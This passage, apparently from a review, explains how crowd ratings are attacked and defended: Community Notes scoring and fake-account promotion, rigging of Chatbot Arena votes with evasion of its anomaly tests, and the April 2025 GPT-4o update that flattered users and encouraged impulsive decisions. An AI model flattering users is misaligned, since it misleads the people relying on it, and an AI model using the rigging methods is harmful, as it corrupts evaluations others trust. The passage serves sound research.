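rating = μ + lᵢ + sᵢ·hⱼ + xᵢ·zⱼ + noise, with sᵢ ≥ 0.

The number sᵢ is the rater's *quality sensitivity*, and the existing model is the special case in which it equals 1 for everyone. Let dᵢⱼ be the part of a rating that remains after subtracting the global mean, the rater's leniency and the product of positions. With the positions held fixed, QS-MF estimates helpfulness as

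hⱼ = Σ sᵢ·dᵢⱼ / (Σ sᵢ² + λ),

where both sums run over the note's raters and λ is a penalty. It estimates each rater's sensitivity from all the notes that person has rated:

sᵢ = max( 0, (Σ hⱼ·dᵢⱼ + λ′) / (Σ hⱼ² + λ′) ).

A rater's sensitivity is the slope of his adjusted ratings against the notes' estimated helpfulness, with a penalty λ′ (about 2.2 with the paper's settings) that pulls it towards 1. If the notes he has rated all have a helpfulness of 0.3 or −0.3, and his ratings are unrelated to it, his expected sensitivity falls to about 0.7 after ten ratings and 0.2 after a hundred. Unlike the trust weights in TTP, sensitivity can't become negative, so when people consistently prefer bad notes, QS-MF ignores their ratings instead of reversing them.

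A standard alternative would give more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well. Goyal and colleagues found that in Community Notes this would favour extreme partisans, whose ratings are easy to predict from their positions. QS-MF instead weights raters only by how closely their ratings track helpfulness after accounting for their positions. The resulting weights were almost uncorrelated with how extreme a rater was (−0.075).

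#### What the real ratings show

The team fitted both models to 45 million real ratings that 412,000 people gave to 365,000 notes on political posts in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. To test whether sensitivity is a lasting trait, they split each person's ratings at random into two halves and estimated sensitivity from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.41 overall and at 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings. So raters differ consistently in how closely they follow the cross-party consensus. But that consensus is an estimate, so the result doesn't show that sensitive raters are better at recognising the truth.

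QS-MF also predicted held-out ratings with 2.6% lower error than the existing model, a small improvement that appeared in all ten random splits.

The paper's main result is that QS-MF needs fewer ratings than the existing model to reach the same accuracy. The team took notes that first received ratings in October 2024 and eventually had at least 200. They estimated each note's helpfulness from random samples of 10 to 160 ratings, then compared each estimate with the one the same model produced later, when it had most of the note's ratings. QS-MF needed 26% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy at 40 ratings, and 40% fewer to match its accuracy at 160. When the team used the earliest ratings instead of random samples, QS-MF's error was 22–41% lower than the existing model's.

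Each model was its own standard of accuracy in this test, so a model that settles quickly on a wrong answer would also score well. The paper's own theory gives another reason for caution. If sensitivities vary, giving all raters equal weight increases the variance of h by a factor of

1 + (variance of s)/(mean of s)².

The middle 80% of the fitted weights lie between 0.79 and 1.21 times the standard weight. If the weights roughly follow a bell curve, the formula implies that QS-MF should save only about 3% of ratings. True sensitivities may vary more than the fitted ones, because the penalty pulls the fitted ones together, but something else must still explain most of the measured saving. The results apply only to notes with many ratings.

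#### Simulated attacks on the real ratings

Goyal and colleagues next replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active raters in the real dataset with those of simulated partisans, random voters and people who always chose "helpful". The simulated raters received average weights of 0.48 to 0.62, compared with 1.00 to 1.12 for the real ones. A randomly chosen simulated rater would have a lower weight than a randomly chosen real one about 96% of the time.

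A second test used coordinated groups of real raters who had each made at least 50 ratings. The team formed 100 groups of people from the same side of the axis and had each group reject an equal number of highly rated notes from the other side. The table shows the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores, in standardised units.

| Raters per group | Existing model | QS-MF | Reduction |
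|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

Squaring exaggerates the protection. With 80 raters per group, the typical movement fell by 17%, from 0.57 to 0.48 standard deviations. These tests also used a version of the existing model that applied the same penalty to every term and left out X's other safeguards, so the results don't measure how well X's full system would have resisted.

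Finally, the team used the real record of who had rated which note to generate artificial ratings for notes whose helpfulness was known. With 30% bad raters, QS-MF reduced the squared error from 0.194 to 0.143. The bad raters' sensitivity was exactly zero and the others' was exactly one, so this result confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could earn a high weight honestly and then abuse it, and that a large enough group could shift the helpfulness scores the method uses to judge every rater. The method starts new raters at full weight, which helps notes appear quickly. Starting them at zero would make fake accounts less useful but delay notes that depend on new raters.

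### Fabricated agreement and X's defences

Requiring support from both camps prevents one camp from winning through numbers, but it also lets coordinated accounts gain influence by posing as members of both. A rater's position depends entirely on past ratings, which the rater controls. If the accounts build opposing rating histories, the algorithm will count their later agreement as strong evidence.

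Selvam and colleagues measured how much this could matter. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X and a fifth is a former intern there, so the paper is the company's most direct account of the problem. For real notes less than two weeks old, they calculated how many added ratings would lift each note's helpfulness above 0.40. They used a copy of the data and changed no notes on the live platform.

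| Notes with a helpfulness below | Share that fewer than ten added ratings could lift above 0.40 |
|---|---|
| −0.05, the threshold for "not helpful" | 0% |
| 0.13, the lowest quarter | 0.5–1.0% |
| 0.24, the lower half | 7.0–10.7% |
| 0.40, all notes below the threshold | 27.2–31.6% |

The ranges reflect different assumptions about how far apart the accounts' positions could be. Notes that both camps clearly reject are hard to promote, while mediocre notes near the threshold are much easier. The paper also proves that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's helpfulness score. This can happen when nearly all the raters are on one side, because the height of the fitted line at the centre is then an extrapolation.

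These figures apply to the matrix factorisation alone. The calculation also assumes that nobody else reacts, whereas a note that X displays attracts more ratings and may lose its status. The full system includes several other checks:

- **Correlated raters.** X looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns. It can drop their ratings or recompute the scores without them. This addresses the copying that the model's independent noise leaves out.
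- **Very active raters.** X recomputes each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the score falls too low, the note needs more ratings.
- **Support from both sides.** The minimum of four "helpful" ratings from each side blocks notes with one-sided support, but it does little against accounts that already appear to be on different sides.
- **Solicited ratings.** X asks some contributors to rate particular notes through notifications or a special feed. It now computes a separate score from these ratings and withholds a note if that score differs too much from the overall one.

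X added the check on solicited ratings in response to this research. The check works because attackers can't choose which accounts X asks. Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note would cost about $30 without the safeguards, almost all of it for maintaining accounts. If X asked only 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample. This increase comes from a cost model, not from observed attacks.

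Selvam and colleagues describe Truong and colleagues' simulations as complementary to their own work. Their new check addresses poor notes that coordinated accounts push above the threshold, but it doesn't rescue good notes that they push below it, because a disagreement between the two scores can only block a note. Selvam and colleagues also acknowledge that some defences, such as a higher threshold or a larger minimum number of ratings, would delay helpful notes.

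## Public votes and user ratings of chatbots

Community Notes can place its raters on an axis because many of the same people rate the same notes. Public ratings of chatbots rarely overlap in this way. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors type in their own prompts and mostly cast only a few votes. A ChatGPT user clicks thumbs-up on a conversation that no other user has seen. This leaves little data for detecting related raters.

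### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023. A visitor enters any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for neither. The site reveals the names afterwards. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site calculates its ranking. It gives each model one Bradley-Terry score and chooses the scores that minimise

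Σ over votes of (1/P(pair)) · (−log of the probability that the scores give to the vote),

where P(pair) is the probability with which the site picked that pair of models. The site shows closely matched pairs more often, and the weights stop those pairs from dominating the result. A model's published rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own.

These margins remain valid in large samples even if win rates don't follow the logistic curve, but they treat votes as independent. The weights correct for how often the site picked each pair, but not for who voted or what they asked. The ranking therefore describes only the population that the site's voters and prompts came from. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

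Graduate students relabeled 160 battles, as the site calls its comparisons, to check the quality of the votes. They agreed with the crowd on 73% to 83% of them, and with each other on 79% or 90%, depending on which models were competing. Ordinary votes therefore contained real information, but the check wasn't designed to detect coordinated votes.

### What one coordinated group can do

Suppose a model has n votes from battles with opponents as strong as it is, and their scores stay fixed. The standard error of its score is then 2/√n. If a group adds k votes, all in the model's favour, the score rises by log(1 + 2k/n), or about 2k/n, which is k/√n standard errors. With 20,000 honest votes, 283 coordinated ones (1.4% of the total) raise the score by two standard errors, enough to look statistically significant. With 80,000 honest votes, the same effect takes 566 coordinated ones (0.7%). The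 group's votes all come from one decision, so they contain about as much evidence as a single vote, but the fit treats them as k independent votes.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Arena's developers to measure the effect by adding simulated votes to an offline copy of about 1.7 million real ones. The simulated attacker recognised the target model's answers 95% of the time, in line with the team's accuracy in tests, and voted only when it identified an answer as the target's.

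| Model | Change in rank | Votes added | Votes the model already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-1.5-pro-exp-0801 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 20,071 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 14,514 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 77,509 |
| claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 47,703 |
| llama-13b | 129th to 125th | 381 | 2,443 |

According to the paper, moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but its own results include two exceptions, one of 1,236 votes and the 3,125 in the table. The two GPT-4o models each fell one place when the added votes reached about 4% of the votes they already had, so a model with more existing votes was harder to move. The offline copy had none of the real site's defences. An attacker would also have to go through many battles that didn't include the target model. The 696 votes that produced a new leader took 45,000 battles.

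*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting in battles that don't include it. All scores are fitted together, so a vote against model B in its battle with C lowers B's score, and a model just below B may then overtake it. In simulations on the same scale of data, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker used only battles that included it. Using only battles without the model still raised it five or six places. The models in these tests started at about 92nd place out of 129, and most of the tests assumed that the attacker knew which models had written the answers. When the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles, the gain fell to four to six places.

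Min and colleagues refer to "hundreds" of votes in their abstract, but their main experiments add 20,000. This number cannot be compared with the roughly 1,000 votes in Huang and colleagues' study, because Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote. By that count, the model that took first place in the table needed 45,000 votes.

A few votes can change a ranking because many models have nearly equal scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes, if they are the right ones, can change the top of a ranking even when no votes are forged. A change of one place between models with nearly equal scores may therefore be weak evidence of a difference in quality, whether or not someone manipulated the votes.

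### Honest votes on chosen prompts

A group can also change the ranking without casting false votes, by choosing what to ask. Suppose models A and B have been compared in 1,000 battles, 990 in English, where A wins 45%, and ten in Hungarian, where A wins 70%. Another 238 Hungarian battles at the same win rate would bring A level with B, even if everyone voted honestly. Only 95 forged votes for A would have the same effect, but a search for false votes could find them.

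Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models to test how far extra votes on favorable prompts could raise a model's rank. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of recorded battles in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places, and adding Hungarian battles moved one from 33rd to 18th. Models rose by up to 14 places when the added battles were chosen by traits such as creativity or mathematical content, which would be harder to notice than a choice by language.

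Part of this gain may be luck. The method picks each model's best result from about 40 languages, some with as few as 20 recorded battles, and repeats that result thousands of times. In a regression, Fleisig and colleagues found larger gains where the best language had fewer battles, as one would expect if chance had produced some of the high ranks. The model might do less well on new prompts in the same language.

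Developers can also affect the ranking through their choice of which models to enter. Adding up to ten copies of a well-chosen model raised some other model by as many as 15 places, though one to seven was more typical. The largest gain from copies and slanted prompts together was 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten. As described earlier for reward models, this happens because Bradley-Terry ranks by average win rate, so the choice of opponents and prompts affects the order. If each model had a single score that fixed its chances against every rival on every prompt, neither copies nor slanted prompts would bias the ranking. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) points out that Arena assumes such a score and did not test the assumption.

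A larger set of votes is harder to manipulate, but only in proportion to its size. When Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter of its size to double, the same percentage of manipulated votes produced about the same gain. Ten per cent of their dataset is 10,000 votes, while ten per cent of the more than five million votes on Arena's text leaderboard would be over 500,000.

### Which assumptions the defences restore

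| Defence | Assumption it supports | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, rate limits, CAPTCHAs | No single party supplies many of the votes | A formula for the attacker's costs |
| Tests for unusual voters | All voters come from one population | 50 real accounts, and simulated attackers |
| Less weight for low-ranked models' wins | Extra models don't change the order of the others | Simulated copies of models |
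| Fixed weights for groups of prompts | Every model faces the same mix of questions | Proposed only |

Identity checks raise the price of a vote. Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

⌈N/k⌉ · (cost of an account) + N · (cost of an action) + (cost of learning to recognise the model),

where N is the number of actions and k is the number that the site allows per account. Without defences, one account is enough and the total is about $440. If the site allowed 100 battles per account, the 45,000 battles in the earlier example would take 450 accounts. The votes would still be coordinated, but fewer people could afford to cast them. In January 2025 Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a test for malicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they have to identify themselves, which would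 change the population that the ranking describes.

Anomaly tests compare each voter with other voters. Chiang and colleagues' test measures how unusual each vote is among past votes on the same pair of chatbots, then combines the results for each user. They tried it on 25 accounts that had sent repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal ones. At the stricter of two settings, it caught only 13 of the 25 bad accounts, even though these spammers had made no effort to hide, and it flagged one normal account. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure is close to the share of flagged accounts that were bad, 13 out of 14.

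Huang and colleagues' version calculates how likely an honest user would be to cast the same sequence of votes. It detects attackers who vote at random in battles that don't include their model, but not those who follow the public ranking in these battles. Publishing a slightly distorted ranking would expose those attackers too, but would also mislead honest readers. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who made some votes look normal could cut the detection rate to 20% and still keep more than 85% of the gain.

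Such tests also need many votes from each account. If an account always votes for the same model in evenly matched battles, the probability of that record arising by chance falls below 1% only at the seventh vote, and the average Arena user in the January 2024 data had cast fewer than three. Rate limits therefore make each of an attacker's accounts harder to detect, because they force the attacker to spread votes over many accounts. Looking for groups of accounts with similar records, as X does for Community Notes, could help, but the tests described here examine one account at a time. These tests may also flag honest people with unusual tastes, since they measure distance from the majority.

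Min and colleagues tried filtering individual votes instead, discarding any vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past scores. Rigging still raised models by six or seven places. The filter also distorts honest data. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, the filter deletes every vote for the weaker one, so the stronger one appears to win every time.

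Reweighting keeps votes that may be coordinated but limits their effect. Fleisig and colleagues gave less weight to wins by models that rank low in head-to-head results. With this weighting, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They used the same data to choose the strength of the weighting, and they didn't test the method against false votes or slanted prompts.

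For slanted prompts, they suggest sorting the prompts into groups and giving each group a fixed weight. If Hungarian counted for 1% of the comparison between A and B however many votes arrived, the extra honest battles would not help A. Even winning every Hungarian battle would raise its overall win rate by only 0.3 percentage points. But Fleisig and colleagues propose equal weights, so with 40 languages each would count for 2.5%. A language with a hundred votes would then have as much influence as English, and a small group could easily dominate its votes. Community Notes similarly limits a group's influence by requiring support across camps, but Arena has too few votes per person to identify camps reliably.

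Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, drop the assumption that all votes are genuine. They attach a number to each claim that one model is better than another: the claim is correct unless more than that many votes were false. The calculation imagines a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on the leading model at every vote. A win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ/2 and a loss by 1 − λ/2, where λ is the size of the bet. If the model has no real advantage, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Each forged vote can multiply it by at most 1 + λ/2, so the claim can withstand

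log(wealth/20) / log(1 + λ/2)

forged votes, rounded down. Suppose a model wins 55% of 10,000 battles. With λ = 0.1, the claim withstands 707 forged votes. No method could certify many more than 1,000, because 1,000 forged wins among 9,000 even battles would produce the same record. Changing real votes after seeing them does about twice as much damage, and the claim withstands only 345 such changes.

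Khosravi and Huo applied a version with several bet sizes to 1.8 million Arena votes. Leads between clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, and the lead in the closest pair they show withstood about 200. In simulated attacks with 400 forged votes, ordinary confidence intervals always supported a false order, while their method did so about 1% of the time. The guarantee covers false votes but not prompts chosen to favor one model, because an honest vote on such a prompt isn't false.

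A claim can withstand fewer forged votes when a developer tests many versions privately and publishes only the best. Khosravi and Huo cite the case of a developer that tested 27 versions, reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). With λ = 0.2, allowing for that selection lowers the number of forged votes a claim can withstand by about 35.

### How much coordinated voting takes place

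Nobody outside Arena knows how many of its votes are coordinated, and its developers may not know either. In a note in Huang and colleagues' paper, the developers said they weren't aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is weak evidence that none took place, because a careful attacker could easily avoid the tests. All the studies above added or changed votes in offline copies, so they estimate the effect of an attack but not how often attacks happen.

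The public voting record alone can't show whether votes are sincere or coordinated, because a thousand enthusiasts who prefer one model's style can leave the same votes as a thousand accounts that a company controls. Counting the accounts that a test flags doesn't give the total number of controlled accounts, because the share it misses depends on how well attackers hide. A panel of verified voters could rejudge a random sample of battles, as the graduate students did. If the public favoured one model much more than the panel did, the ranking would be a poor measure of the panel's preferences, but the gap could still reflect a difference in taste. Payment records or shared control of accounts would be better evidence of coordination than the votes.

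### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Honest users can push a system in a direction its developer doesn't want, even without coordinating. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

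The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. None of its deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

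A shared bias can explain why the A/B tests didn't reveal a problem. Suppose users approve of 70% of candid answers and 74% of flattering ones. With 10,000 ratings of each, the difference is more than six standard errors. More ratings would reduce the random error, but the tests would still measure what people like at the moment they click. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the A/B tests were a poor check on any bias in those clicks. The few expert testers judged the model differently, and their doubts provided information that more clicks could not.

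OpenAI is cautious about how much the clicks contributed. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in combination. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, OpenAI said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that future training would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

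Changes that look harmless separately could combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, and two new signals each score it 0.6 points above. Adding one new signal leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.4 points, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Removing either new signal would prevent the problem, so it makes little sense to divide the blame between them.

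The episode shows that a model can do well with users in A/B tests and still behave badly enough for its developer to withdraw it within days. It doesn't establish that the clicks caused the behaviour, because OpenAI's accounts report no comparison with a version trained without them, and outsiders lack the training data and reward weights to run one. A direct test would train the same model with every combination of the three named changes, eight versions in all, and measure sycophancy in each using judges who did not contribute to the training signal.
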